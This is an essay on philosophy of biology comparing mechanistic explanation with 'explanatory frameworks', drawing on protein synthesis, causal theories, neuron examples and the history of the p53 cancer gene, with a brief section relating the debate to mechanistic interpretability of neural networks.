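# Mechanistic and framework-based explanation in biology, and what the difference means for explaining neural networks

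## What are mechanistic explanations and explanatory frameworks?

A mechanistic explanation describes the parts that produce something, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Philosophers of biology have come to treat this as the standard form of explanation in the life sciences, and some hold that explaining a living system always means finding its mechanism. *What Mechanisms Can't Do* (Blasimme, Maugeri and Germain, 2013) argues from the history of cancer research that biologists also rely on an "explanatory framework", which is more general than any mechanism, to decide which mechanisms are worth looking for and which ones count. The same disagreement now matters for artificial neural networks, because some researchers also explain these networks by their mechanisms.

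### How a cell makes a protein

Proteins carry out many of the functions of a cell. Each protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty kinds. The order of the amino acids largely determines what the protein can do, and that order comes from a gene, a stretch of DNA. DNA is also a chain, made of four kinds of chemical unit called bases.

The cell starts by copying the gene into a related molecule, messenger RNA. The messenger RNA then binds to a ribosome, a large molecular assembly that builds the protein. Small molecules called transfer RNAs bring in amino acids one at a time. Each transfer RNA has a short run of bases that sticks to matching bases on the messenger RNA through weak attractions (hydrogen bonds), so the order of bases on the messenger RNA fixes the order in which the amino acids arrive. Neighbouring amino acids then bond to each other to form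 the protein. Biologists abbreviate this process as DNA → RNA → protein.

This is a central example in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), one of the most cited papers its journal has published (Franklin-Hall, 2016, *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*). The paper defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. In this example, the entities, or parts, are the DNA, the RNAs, the ribosome and the amino acids. The activities are what the parts do, such as copying, binding and bonding. Organisation covers where the parts are, which way they face, and the order and speed of their activities. Location matters, for instance, because a transfer RNA contributes to the protein only if it brings its amino acid to the ribosome.

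The history of research on protein synthesis gives a good reason to require activities in a mechanistic explanation, as well as parts and their properties. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of protein synthesis that showed the energy supply and the site where proteins form, but no step that could put the amino acids in order. The molecular biologist James Watson included an ordering step in his 1954 diagram. He supposed that RNA had holes of various shapes and that each amino acid dropped into the hole that fitted it. The idea was reasonable, but it was wrong. DNA sequences differ a great deal between species, but the RNA in ribosomes, where most of the cell's RNA sits, turned out to be very similar across species, so it could hardly have had the right holes for such different proteins. Both diagrams lacked an activity, the hydrogen bonding between messenger and carrier.

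Machamer and colleagues call an incomplete description like Zamecnik's a mechanism sketch. A mechanism schema is a deliberately abstract description that a biologist can fill in with known details. The classic example is DNA → RNA → protein. A schema need not hold in every case. In some viruses the sequence is RNA → protein, and in retroviruses it is RNA → DNA → RNA → protein.

They also concede that every description of a mechanism stops at some level. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and chemical bonds, rather than going on to quantum physics, because researchers in their field regard molecules and bonds as unproblematic. The stopping point varies between fields and over time. So even on the mechanists' own account, what counts as a finished explanation depends partly on what researchers in a field take for granted.

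Other philosophers soon offered rival definitions. Many now accept a looser one, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), in which a mechanism consists of parts whose activities and interactions, given their organisation, are responsible for the phenomenon. It drops the earlier requirement of regularity to include mechanisms that work irregularly or only once. Neither definition requires the parts to push and pull like clockwork. Machamer and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming all explanations are mechanistic, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, limited their claim to "many cases in the life sciences".

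### From laws to causes

The mechanists were reacting against a theory proposed by Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in 1948, which held that to explain an event is to deduce it from laws of nature and initial conditions. Ross's *Explanation in Biology* retells Hempel's example of a thermometer in boiling water, whose mercury first dips and then climbs. The glass heats up first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass did. The dip and the climb can be deduced from the laws of heat conduction and expansion, plus the facts about this thermometer.

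Biology has few laws from which to make such a deduction. Ohm's law describes some of what happens when nerve cells signal to each other, but Machamer and colleagues point out that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA. Even DNA → RNA → protein has exceptions among viruses, and nobody thinks they stop it from explaining how a liver cell makes its proteins. Bechtel and Abrahamsen think philosophers overlooked mechanisms for so long because they took physics, and a particular picture of explanation in physics, as their model.

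Outside biology, too, a fact can be deduced from laws without being explained. Suppose the sun stands at 45 degrees and a flagpole is ten metres high. We can deduce from the pole's height and the laws of optics that its shadow on level ground is ten metres long. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the length of its shadow, and no one believes the pole is ten metres high because of its shadow. Similarly, a falling barometer predicts a storm quite reliably but does not explain it, since a drop in air pressure produces both.

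Causal theories handle these cases directly, because the pole causes the shadow by blocking the light, and the shadow does not cause the pole. A causal claim also needs to hold only under certain conditions, so an explanation that is correct for guinea pigs can be false for mice. According to Ross, this is a large part of why causal theories displaced Hempel's.

On the most widely used account of causation, from the philosopher James Woodward, X is a cause of Y if intervening to change X, under the background conditions in question, would change Y. Forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring a storm, so the needle is not a cause of storms. Changing a certain gene early in a guinea pig's development would give it a grey or black coat instead of a brown one, so the gene is a cause of the brown coat.

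Oxygen, by contrast, does not explain why the guinea pig is brown and not black. The animal needs oxygen to live, but changing the supply does not switch its coat from one colour to the other. Ross concludes that nobody can judge an explanation until the explanandum, the thing to be explained, is stated precisely, including what it is contrasted with.

The test applies to the parts of a mechanism too. If someone changed a single base in a gene and protein synthesis otherwise ran as usual, the cell could produce a protein that binds more tightly. Some interventions of this kind are real experiments, such as Muller's use of X-rays to alter genes in 1927, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* cites. Others are hypothetical. No one can move the moon, but it still counts as a cause of the tides because there is good reason to think that moving it would change them.

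### What a framework is

The original case for explanatory frameworks came from cancer, and following it requires a few terms. A mutation is a lasting change in a cell's DNA. Most mutations don't benefit the cell, but a driver mutation gives it an advantage in growth or survival and is thought to contribute to cancer. An oncogene is a gene that promotes cancer when it is altered or overactive. A tumour suppressor is a gene whose normal product protects against cancer, so losing it raises the risk. A stem cell can renew itself by dividing and can also produce more specialised cells. Some tumours appear to contain cancer stem cells, which have similar abilities and can regrow the tumour.

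The clearest example of an explanatory framework is what historians and biologists call the oncogene paradigm. Its core idea is that cancer results from changes in a specific set of genes, called oncogenes and tumour suppressors, and that a normal cell usually becomes malignant only after a series of such changes. This idea is not yet a mechanism, because it doesn't specify particular genes or the chain of molecular events. Blasimme and colleagues also count the accompanying hypotheses, standards of evidence and laboratory techniques as part of a framework. Unlike rival theories, two frameworks can be in use at the same time, and one can slowly lose support without anyone refuting it.

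The two early diagrams of protein synthesis help show why a philosopher might want the notion of an explanatory framework. Zamecnik and Watson were working on the same process within a year of each other, but Zamecnik, a biochemist, drew the energy it involved, while Watson, a molecular biologist, drew the order of the amino acids. The difference probably came from what each field set out to explain rather than from the cell itself.

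### Three things a framework might do

"Frameworks matter to explanation" can mean at least three different things, and much of the argument depends on which one is at stake.

A framework may *guide* which mechanisms researchers look for. For example, biologists who believe that altered genes cause cancer will test whether suspect genes can turn normal cells malignant.

An explanatory framework may have a *selecting* role, determining which known causes belong in an explanation and in how much detail. Some selection is unavoidable because the known causes of anything run back to the Big Bang and down to fundamental physics. For example, a public-health researcher explaining lung cancer in a population cites smoking and leaves out the individual carcinogens in the smoke, though she knows about both.

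A general principle may instead have an *explaining* role, by answering a why-question that a description of the mechanism leaves open. One such question is why no elephants are ten times as tall as the ones we have. If an animal keeps its shape and doubles in height, its weight goes up eightfold (2³) but the cross-section of its legs only fourfold (2²), so each square centimetre of leg carries twice the load. At ten times the height, each square centimetre carries ten times the load. This is the square-cube law, and the reasoning requires almost no information about the animal's insides.

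Defenders of mechanisms can agree that a researcher's convictions guide the search for an explanation and still hold that the explanation itself contains only the mechanism. The remaining question is mostly historical: whether frameworks did guide research in a given case.

The selecting role of frameworks is harder to concede and to establish. Ross gets the right answer in the smoking example without any framework. Cigarettes differ in their carcinogens, so removing any single carcinogen would prevent only a fraction of the cases in a population, whereas stopping smoking would prevent most of them. For a particular patient, the individual carcinogen may well be the better explanation. If a precise question and the intervention test always settled which explanation was better, a framework would have nothing left to select. Blasimme and colleagues reply that in real research relevance comes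 in degrees, and that scientists mostly do not know the degrees.

Of the roles proposed for frameworks, only the explaining role directly contradicts the view that mechanisms alone explain. On this point, Blasimme and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They accept that explanations in the life sciences generally take the form of mechanisms, and they say that a framework does not itself explain. The case for the explaining role therefore has to rest largely on mathematical examples like the square-cube law. This evidence can't simply be added to the historical evidence, because the two support different claims. Even a convincing history of how the oncogene paradigm guided researchers would not show that general principles explain, which is what the mathematical examples are meant to establish, and those examples are not evidence that the paradigm guided anyone.

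### Neural networks, briefly

A neural network is a computer program made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers that each pass numbers to the next. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule replaces negative totals with zero. The result is the unit's *activation*. For example, if a unit receives 2 and 3 and has weights of 0.5 and −1, its total is 1 − 3 = −2, so its activation is 0. If the second weight were 1, the total and the activation would both be 4.

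Programmers set a network's weights by *training* it rather than by hand. The weights start out random. A procedure then compares the network's output with the desired output, nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each new input. A language model is a large network of this kind, first trained to predict the next piece of a text.

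The vocabulary of mechanisms applies fairly easily to neural networks. The units are the parts, their calculations are the activities, and the pattern of connections and weights is the organisation. Intervening on a network is far easier than intervening on a cell, since a researcher with access to the program can set one activation to zero, run the same input again and compare the outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that explains trained networks by finding the internal parts and computations that cause their outputs.

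The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes explaining something by its causal history from explaining it by its inner workings, and this distinction also applies to neural networks. A balloon expands because someone heated it, and also because the gas molecules inside it, now moving faster, strike the rubber harder. Likewise, if a network keeps mistaking handwritten sevens for ones, the explanation might be the examples it was trained on or the calculation it now performs. Both explanations are causal, but only the second describes the mechanism at work when the network makes the mistake.

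## What could a framework add to a mechanism, and how do defenders of mechanisms reply?

A complete causal history of an event contains far more than we need to explain it, and a theory of explanation ought to tell us what to leave out. Suppose a pool player chalks her cue, strikes the cue ball and sinks the eight ball. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and leaves a spot of chalk on it. Both effects come from the same collision and travel across the table with the ball, but only the momentum helps to explain why the eight ball went in.

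### Momentum and chalk

Hitchcock (1995), in *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance*, used this example against Wesley Salmon, whose causal theory was one of the main alternatives to Hempel's. Salmon held that explaining an event means locating it in a network of causal processes and interactions. His test for a causal process was whether it can carry a mark. A flying baseball passes because a scuff from sandpaper stays on it. A spot of laser light sweeping along a wall fails because a filter that dims the spot at one place has no effect on it further along.

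The test is good at telling real causal processes from moving images, but it doesn't show which properties of a real process matter. The cue ball's blue spot and its momentum are both marks. Salmon's account of the shot includes a cue, a collision and a rolling ball, but it gives no reason to think the momentum matters more than the colour.

Hitchcock favoured the momentum over the chalk as an explanation because the eight ball would still have dropped if the cue had left no chalk. He concluded only that, whatever explanatory relevance turns out to be, a successful theory must make it look roughly like this kind of counterfactual dependence.

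Carl Craver, who co-wrote *Thinking about Mechanisms* with two other philosophers, went further in a 2007 book and adopted Woodward's intervention test. For example, changing a cue ball's momentum changes where the eight ball goes, but changing its colour doesn't, so only the momentum is relevant to where the eight ball goes.

*What Mechanisms Can't Do* objects that the claim about colour is false if one measures finely enough, because chalk has mass. A milligram of chalk makes a 170-gram ball heavier by about six parts in a million, so the same stroke sends it off very slightly slower. The chalk is therefore a cause of the ball's exact motion. Pool players ignore it because the amount of chalk hardly varies and they only care whether the ball goes in.

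Craver replies that causal relations are objective, but which of them are relevant "depends on what you are trying to explain". If we want to explain whether the eight ball dropped, rather than its exact path, then ordinary amounts of chalk make no difference and the intervention test excludes them. This answer seems good enough for pool.

It is harder to know how much difference each cause makes in a cell, because a great many things affect any given outcome and biologists study a process under only a few of the conditions in which it runs. A protein that makes almost no difference in a dish might make a large one in an animal. Craver treats this as a practical difficulty that doesn't count against the ideal. Blasimme and colleagues reply that biologists always face this difficulty, and have to treat some causes as more important than others before they know how much difference each one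 makes. A philosopher who wants to understand biologists' explanations, they argue, has to understand how biologists make that choice.

But the two sides mean different things by "relevant". Craver means the difference a cause really makes, while Blasimme and colleagues say they mean the importance researchers give to a cause in practice. When a field is mistaken about what matters, the two meanings pick out different causes as relevant, and some of the argument for frameworks depends on which meaning is used.

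### Quarter-neurons

Franklin-Hall gives a reason to doubt that the problem disappears once biologists know every effect and have stated their question exactly. Her example is a nerve cell that releases signalling molecules (neurotransmitters) at one end when it receives them at the other. In the textbook explanation, neurotransmitters bind to channels in the cell's membrane and open them. Sodium rushes in and changes the voltage across the membrane, which opens more channels further along, and so on down the cell. At the far end, the voltage change lets in calcium, which causes small packets of neurotransmitter to fuse with the membrane and empty outside the cell.

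She compares it with three worse explanations. Suppose that binding also makes the membrane vibrate slightly, with no further consequences. The first explanation would be that neurotransmitters make the membrane vibrate, calcium then enters, and release follows. The second would treat the cell as four equal chunks, where the first changes state, which changes the second, and so on to the fourth, which releases the neurotransmitter. The third would describe every atom. None of these accounts is wrong about the order of events, and each describes organised parts that change in regular ways.

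Woodward's test rules out the vibration, because stopping it would not stop the release. The chunks, such as quarter-neurons, are harder to rule out. Craver requires, among other things, that several independent kinds of instrument can detect a genuine part, that researchers can manipulate it to change other things, that it exists under normal conditions, and that its properties are stable. Quarter-neurons meet all four of these requirements. An electron microscope, for instance, records how dense the material is at each point, and the scientist decides where one part stops and the next begins. A quarter-neuron's relevant properties are also stable, since it keeps its capacity to pass on the signal for as long as the cell does.

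Craver has a more elaborate test, *mutual manipulability*. A part is a component of a mechanism if changing the part can change what the whole does, and activating the whole can change what the part does. The chunks pass this test too, because damaging a quarter of a neuron stops the neuron from working properly, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes the state of every quarter.

A mechanism's parts have parts of their own, down to atoms, so mechanists need to say how far down an explanation should go. Many say that it should describe only the mechanism's immediate parts and leave the parts of those parts for another explanation. But we can't identify the immediate parts without knowing what counts as a part, so we still need a way to divide the mechanism into parts. Franklin-Hall also sees an inconsistency. Mechanists think that opening a black box improves an explanation,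 so they need to say why opening the boxes inside it would not improve it further.

Machamer and colleagues leaned toward the view that the good parts are the ones scientists in the field accept, since they let each field choose its own stopping point. Franklin-Hall compares this to saying that a species is whatever taxonomists call a species. This describes what the experts do without explaining what makes them right.

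Her argument partly supports the case for frameworks. Ross's treatment of smoking suggested that an exact question and the intervention test might be enough to decide what belongs in an explanation. The quarter-neuron account answers the same question as the textbook account and passes the same tests, so something else must favour channels over chunks, but that need not be a framework. Defending channels on the grounds that the neuroscientists' framework uses them just repeats the taxonomist's answer in different words. A better defence would give reasons for preferring channels. For example, the same kinds of channel turn up in other cells, and a toxin that blocks one kind has effects that the textbook account predicts and the chunk account does not. A mechanist can accept those reasons without appealing to a framework.

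Franklin-Hall herself doesn't conclude that mechanists are wrong. She calls their account "a story half-told".

### Describing a mechanism and explaining with it

In *On Molecular Mechanisms and Contexts of Physical Explanation*, Boniolo (2012) proposes that a description of a mechanism isn't yet an explanation. He compares it to the booklet that comes with an appliance. The booklet covers how the parts fit together, what the appliance does, where its energy comes from, what switches it on and which states it goes through. An explanation begins when someone asks *why* it goes from one state to the next.

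Boniolo's example is the disposal of p53, a protein that helps to protect cells from becoming cancerous. Another protein, MDM2, binds to p53 and helps attach a chemical label that marks it for destruction by the cell's waste machinery. p53 also switches on the gene for MDM2, so a rise in p53 tends to correct itself. Boniolo regards all of this as description. To explain the process, we would have to say why p53 and MDM2 bind, which we can do in many ways. We can say that the two molecules interact, which is true but explains very little. We can say that heat keeps molecules in constant motion and that these two have surfaces that fit together when they collide. Or we can calculate the behaviour of their electrons from quantum mechanics. Boniolo thinks the right answer depends on who is asking and in what context.

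Little of this should worry a mechanist. Someone who asks why one step follows from another is asking for an activity, and Machamer and colleagues included activities in their definition of a mechanism to answer such questions. Colliding molecules with matching surfaces are a mechanism one level down. Boniolo's remarks about context are more useful, because people can use the same words to ask for different things. A chemist designing a drug to keep p53 and MDM2 apart wants to know which surface to block, while a physicist may want to know what holds the surfaces together. Still, the question determines what the explanation should include, as in Craver's reply about the chalk.

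### The 2013 argument

The argument of *What Mechanisms Can’t Do* can be set out in five steps:

1. A mechanistic explanation should contain all the relevant parts and activities and none of the irrelevant ones, at a suitable level of detail. (This is Craver's own standard.)
2. Relevance comes in degrees, and biologists mostly don't know the degrees.
3. So the mechanism alone cannot tell a biologist what to include, how finely to describe it or where to look next.
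4. Biologists nevertheless make these decisions, and they make them with the help of general ideas about the phenomenon and the evidence and techniques that go with those ideas.
5. The strategies that mechanists have proposed for discovering mechanisms do not account for these decisions.

The conclusion is that a philosophy of biology that mentions only mechanisms is incomplete.

The opening standard comes from mechanists themselves, and the claim about degrees is hard to deny for something as complicated as cancer. The claim that biologists rely on general ideas is historical, and its main evidence is the changing status of the p53 gene. The inference in the middle is weaker than it looks, because mechanists accept that a biologist studying one mechanism also knows about other mechanisms and earlier experiments, and these may tell her a good deal about what to include.

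Blasimme and colleagues also state a stronger conclusion, that mechanisms are relevant to explanation "only insofar as they are embedded into broader explanatory frameworks". This follows only if "relevant" means "treated as relevant by researchers". If damaged genes contribute to tumours now, they also did in 1900, when nobody had the oncogene paradigm or knew what genes are made of.

A framework includes hunches, abstract outlines of mechanisms, and data from various instruments and experiments, as well as the hypotheses, standards of evidence and techniques that accompany its core idea. Historians and biologists have used other names for frameworks, including "paradigms", "visions", "metaphors" and "theory-method packages". Blasimme and colleagues chose a new term partly because the old ones carry philosophical baggage.

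They deny that a framework is a theory, because it contains no laws. Nobody can deduce from the oncogene paradigm that a particular person will develop a particular tumour, or even calculate the odds. They also deny that it is a paradigm in the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's sense. When one Kuhnian paradigm replaces another, scientists on the two sides see the world so differently that they struggle to compare their views. Cancer researchers with different frameworks, by contrast, share the methods and background beliefs of molecular biology, and many use more than one framework.

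The return of tumours after treatment illustrates this coexistence. On an older explanation, treatment kills most of the tumour, but cells that have evolved resistance survive and multiply. On the cancer stem cell hypothesis, the survivors are rare stem-like cells that ordinary treatment fails to kill. Supporters of this newer hypothesis generally accept that evolved resistance accounts for some relapses, but they think stem-like cells matter more. Kuhn's picture of rival worlds fits this case badly, because both sides recognise the same two causes and disagree about how much weight to give each.

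### Darden's strategies for finding mechanisms

Lindley Darden, another of the three philosophers who wrote *Thinking about Mechanisms*, has a rival account of what guides the search for mechanisms. Her *Strategies for Discovering Mechanisms* (2002) describes several ways of working out what an unknown mechanism might be.

In *schema instantiation*, a researcher takes an abstract outline and fills in the details. In one such outline, variants are produced and exposed to a challenge, and some do better than others. Filling it in with finches, a drought and hard seeds gives an explanation of stout beaks. Using immune cells instead of finches gives the clonal selection theory of how the body comes to produce suitable antibodies. An outline can also mislead. Biochemists first approached protein synthesis with a general outline for reactions that need energy, which did not include DNA or RNA.

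*Modular subassembly* means building a hypothetical mechanism out of working units that biologists already know. For example, researchers discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA, in 1970. In 1988 the biologist John Cairns and his colleagues included it in a proposed mechanism for how bacteria might produce useful mutations in response to their surroundings. Later work found that the enzyme played no such role, so the proposed mechanism was possible but incorrect.

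In *forward and backward chaining*, a researcher uses a known stage of a mechanism to work out the next stage or the previous one. Watson and Crick saw from the paired bases of DNA how a cell might copy it. Zamecnik and his colleague Mahlon Hoagland started with the finished protein and reasoned backward. The strong bonds between its amino acids take energy to form, so they looked for an energy-rich substance in the preceding step. They isolated one and were surprised to find it attached to RNA. Molecular biologists were meanwhile reasoning forward from DNA, and the two groups' accounts met between DNA and protein. Darden and Craver, in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, credit this exchange between fields with closing the gaps in the account.

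Blasimme and colleagues think none of this amounts to what a framework does. They suspect that schema instantiation is circular, because if outlines come from mechanisms, the search both starts and ends with mechanisms. This isn't convincing, because Darden lists several sources of outlines, including older theories, mechanisms in neighbouring fields and guesses about what roles the missing parts must play. Taking an outline from evolution and using it to look for a mechanism in the immune system isn't circular.

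They have a stronger case when they say that the other strategies take relevance for granted. Backward chaining helps a researcher who has already decided to study protein synthesis, but it gives her no reason to choose that process over the thousands of others in the cell, or to suspect that it is related to cancer. Darden never said it would, however. She calls her strategies "advisory" and says that her list may be incomplete.

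A framework also has a lot in common with one of her outlines. The core of the oncogene paradigm, that a cell becomes malignant through a series of changes to certain genes, closely resembles a mechanism schema. The framework adds evidence for expecting mechanisms of that form and laboratory methods for finding them, which is a real but modest addition to a bare outline.

### Guiding, selecting and the mechanist's reply

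Blasimme and colleagues concede that a framework does not itself explain, so they have only its guiding and selecting roles left to defend. This makes the mechanist's defence much easier.

A mechanist can accept that frameworks guide research and say that this role belongs to discovery. Researchers find mechanisms for many reasons, including luck and the terms of a grant, and these reasons don't affect whether a mechanism exists or what it produces. Two mechanists, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, had already accepted the guiding role in 1993, when they wrote that scientists "develop conceptual frameworks to determine a particular way of decomposing nature into systems". Blasimme and colleagues quote this passage and object only that Bechtel and Richardson draw too sharp a line between causes inside the mechanism and causes outside it.

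A framework's role in selecting what an explanation includes is harder to dismiss as a mere aid to discovery, because scientists still have to select after the discovery is done. Suppose biologists knew every cause of a particular tumour, including the mutations, the inflammation, the hormones, the neighbouring cells and the patient's age. To explain the tumour, they would still have to choose which causes to mention and how finely to describe them.

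Mechanists have a reply to this as well, which Eric Hochstein recounts in *Mechanistic Mayhem*. Craver and David Kaplan had proposed that, other things being equal, a model explains more when more of it corresponds to the real parts and causes. Critics took them to mean that more detail is always better, and pointed to models that explain well because they leave detail out. In 2020 Craver and Kaplan answered that they had meant *relevant* detail. This clears up the misunderstanding but leaves the original problem of how to decide which details are relevant.

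Hochstein's proposal helps locate the disagreement by separating the mechanism in the world, the representations people make of it (such as diagrams or equations), and the explanation, which is an answer to a why-question. Philosophers who say that mechanisms themselves explain are often thinking of the world, where a cut brake line is responsible for a car crash whether or not anyone investigates. Those who say that explaining takes more than a mechanism are often thinking of the answer somebody gives. Craver makes much the same distinctions in different words, and he allows that an explanatory text can be "accurate enough and complete enough, depending on the pragmatic context".

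On this view, a framework adds nothing to the mechanism itself, but it can affect how a biologist represents it and which why-question she answers. "Mechanisms explain cancer" and "biologists need frameworks to explain cancer" can then both be true. Much of the disagreement arises because "explain" means being responsible for cancer in the first claim and giving an account of it in the second.

Not all of it does, though. Two oncologists might disagree about whether the explanation of a tumour should include a mutated gene or the tissue around it. They may be asking different questions, in which case there is no real conflict. Or they may be making different guesses about effects that nobody has measured. Their frameworks are then substitutes for missing data, and will matter less as the data come in. But they may also agree about the question and the size of every effect, and still choose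 different parts or a different level of detail. Only then would a framework be permanently needed to make the selection. The quarter-neurons show that facts and questions can leave such a choice open, but a convincing case for frameworks needs two descriptions that working biologists do defend, and nobody would seriously defend the quarter-neurons.

Hochstein also argues that an explanation can depend on knowledge it doesn't mention, a point that defenders of frameworks could borrow. Biologists often explain how a cell makes some substance by listing a metabolic pathway, a chain in which each chemical leads to the next, without saying how each step works. The list is a better explanation when biologists also know how the steps work, because they can then predict in which organisms and under what conditions the pathway will break down. A framework might be unstated background of this kind,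 but the background Hochstein has in mind is knowledge of mechanisms, spread over many models. A mechanist can say the same about much of the oncogene paradigm, since "cancer results from changes in certain genes" sums up what biologists have learned from many individual mechanisms. The paradigm's laboratory techniques and standards of evidence fit this description less easily, but they look more like aids to discovery.

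### Can a framework be wrong, and where does it end?

Blasimme and colleagues say that frameworks cannot be falsified, and that this is one reason two of them can coexist. This is not much of a problem when a framework's role is to guide research. Advice about where to look can be useful or useless without being true or false, and researchers will drop it if it stops producing results.

It is a serious problem for the selecting role if no possible evidence can count against a framework's ranking of causes. When two such frameworks rank the same causes differently, a biologist has no better reason than habit or fashion to prefer one, so it would be odd to say that her choice improves the explanation.

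The individual hypotheses in a framework can be tested. For example, researchers could test the claim that stem-like cells cause most relapses by finding a treatment that destroys those cells and seeing whether fewer tumours come back. The framework as a whole escapes refutation because its supporters can give up one hypothesis and keep the rest, along with the name. Its authority to select what matters therefore has to come from the parts that evidence could have overturned. But those parts are mostly causal claims, which mechanists have no objection to, so the better a framework justifies its selections, the less it looks like something mechanists have left out.

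Blasimme and colleagues also give no rule for when an addition makes a new framework and when it extends an old one. They count oncogenes and tumour suppressors as part of a single oncogene paradigm, although researchers identified oncogenes first and the two work in opposite ways. They count the cancer stem cell hypothesis as a separate framework, even though they describe a 2009 study as fully integrating it with the oncogene paradigm.

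"Framework" is a vague term, as are many useful ones, such as "disease", but its vagueness matters here because the case for frameworks includes a historical claim, that a change of framework led researchers to study certain genes. If a historian treats the researchers' interest in those genes as the evidence that the framework changed, the claim is true by definition and can't support the case for frameworks. She has to date the change in some other way, perhaps by when laboratories adopted a new test or when review articles began to describe cancer differently, and then check whether the interest in the genes came afterwards.

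## Does the history of the p53 gene show frameworks at work?

The gene for the protein p53 is mutated in about half of all human cancers, more than any other gene (Levine, 2019, *The many faces of p53*). When several laboratories discovered the protein in 1979, nobody knew what it did. *What Mechanisms Can't Do* argues from the gene's history that biologists had a reason to investigate p53 as a cause of cancer only once the oncogene paradigm had displaced an older view, and that the paradigm then directed the work on p53's mechanism. The history supports part of this argument, but for four years the paradigm's own laboratory test gave biologists the wrong idea about p53.

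### A protein attached to a viral one

Before the oncogene paradigm, many biologists held what the historian Michel Morange calls the "regulatory vision" of cancer. They thought a cell turns cancerous when something disrupts the control of its genes, most likely a virus. The US National Institutes of Health ran a Virus Cancer Program from 1964 to 1978. Biologists already knew that radiation causes mutations and cancer, but they fitted these facts into the regulatory view and gave them little weight.

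One of the viruses they studied was SV40, a monkey virus that can turn rodent cells cancerous, or *transform* them. The transformed cells make a viral protein called the large T antigen. In 1979 several groups used antibodies to pull T antigen out of such cells, and one of the cell's own proteins came out attached to it. Biologists eventually called this protein p53, after its apparent weight of 53,000 daltons (a hydrogen atom weighs about one).

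Cells in which p53 and T antigen had joined contained about a hundred times as much p53 as normal cells. Levine, who led one of the groups, describes an experiment with a temperature-sensitive version of T antigen. The two proteins stuck together at a temperature where the virus transformed the cells, but not at one where the cells behaved normally. This linked p53 to transformation without showing which caused the other. Daniel Linzer and Levine suggested in 1979 that the infection, or the transformation itself, might trigger the production of p53.

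Blasimme and colleagues take this as the standard reading of the time, and say that nobody had even proposed p53 as a cause of cancer. Opinion may have been less uniform than that. The review *Mutant p53 Gain-of-Function* describes two of the 1979 papers, including Linzer and Levine's, as suggesting that p53 was a key element in how the virus transforms cells. A virus was clearly not essential, either. Lloyd Old's laboratory in New York found the same protein in mouse tumours that a chemical had produced, and in cancer cells with no sign of infection, as Weinberg (2019), in *How TP53 (almost) became an oncogene*, recounts. (TP53 is the formal name of the human gene.)

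### The test with ras

Two findings in the mid-1970s helped turn biologists toward genes. In 1975 researchers showed that many known carcinogens also cause mutations. The next year Harold Varmus and Michael Bishop's group reported that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus, *src*, came from a gene that normal cells carry. In 1979 Robert Weinberg's laboratory found that DNA from chemically transformed mouse cells could transform other cells, with no virus involved.

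The experiments that put p53 on the list of oncogenes grew out of the failure of a mutant *ras* gene to transform cells taken fresh from rat embryos. The same gene did transform a laboratory line of mouse cells that already divided indefinitely. In 1983 Hartmut Land and Luis Parada, in Weinberg's laboratory, added a second oncogene, *myc*, along with *ras*, and the rat cells became cancerous. H. Earl Ruley got a similar result with *ras* and a viral gene called E1A. The successful pairs seemed to combine one gene whose protein works in the main body of the cell with one whose protein works in the nucleus.

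p53 looked like a good candidate for the second member of such a pair. Like the *myc* protein, it sits in the nucleus, breaks down quickly and is more abundant in fast-growing cells. So in 1984 Parada and colleagues added p53 and *ras* to rat embryo cells. Transformed cells pile up into visible colonies, which the experimenters can count. Colonies appeared when the cells received both genes, and none appeared with either gene alone. Two other papers that year reported similar results. Parada and colleagues concluded that the expression of p53 "can be more than a consequence of the cancer state".

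According to Blasimme and colleagues, looking for p53's role in causing cancer made no sense while the regulatory view was dominant, and the oncogene paradigm supplied both the reason to look and the means. The claim about the oncogene paradigm is convincing, because only somebody who thinks a gene can make a cell cancerous would think of adding a gene to healthy cells and waiting for colonies.

The timing, though, fits better with biologists lacking the means to test p53 than with their lacking a reason to. Weinberg recalls that the discoveries of 1976 and 1979 had already persuaded cancer biologists that oncogenes drive the disease. He was a leader of that research and was writing forty years later, so he may overstate how quickly others were persuaded. But if he is even roughly right, the framework was available when p53 was discovered, and biologists still took five years to test the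 gene. In the meantime they had to clone it, which meant isolating a copy of its DNA that they could multiply and put into cells, and somebody had to discover that fresh rat cells need two oncogenes to become cancerous. Researchers applied the two-gene test to p53 within about a year of its development.

The reasoning that led to p53 was also more specific than "cancer comes from altered genes", which would have been a reason to try any gene linked to cancer. Weinberg's laboratory had an outline with two places, one for a gene acting in the nucleus and one for a gene acting outside it, and p53 had the right properties for the first. This closely resembles Darden's schema instantiation, in which a researcher fills in an abstract outline of a mechanism, though Blasimme and colleagues say that her strategies play only a small part in cases like this one.

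### The clones were mutants

One p53 clone transformed cells, but another that differed from it by a single amino acid did not. The difference could have been a harmless variation or a mistake in reading the sequence. If it was a mutation, nobody knew which clone was the mutant. Levine and Moshe Oren, whose laboratories had got the conflicting results, exchanged clones. Each reproduced the other's result, so the cause lay in the DNA rather than in how either laboratory ran the experiment.

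By 1988 biologists had found that the transforming clones all contained mutations. They had often copied the gene from tumour cells or from cell lines that grow indefinitely, because these make plenty of p53, but such cells tend to have a damaged version of the gene. One or two changed bases were enough to make it transform cells. The normal gene did not transform rat cells, with or without *ras*.

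Levine's group then asked whether normal p53 might instead prevent transformation. In *The p53 Proto-Oncogene Can Act as a Suppressor of Transformation*, Finlay, Hinds and Levine (1989) added different combinations of genes to rat embryo cells and counted the colonies about two weeks later.

| Genes added | Average number of colonies |
|---|---|
| *ras* and normal p53 | 0.1 |
| *ras* and mutant p53 | 13 |
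| *ras*, mutant p53 and normal p53 | 0.3 |
| *ras* and E1A | 69 |
| *ras*, E1A and normal p53 | 23 |
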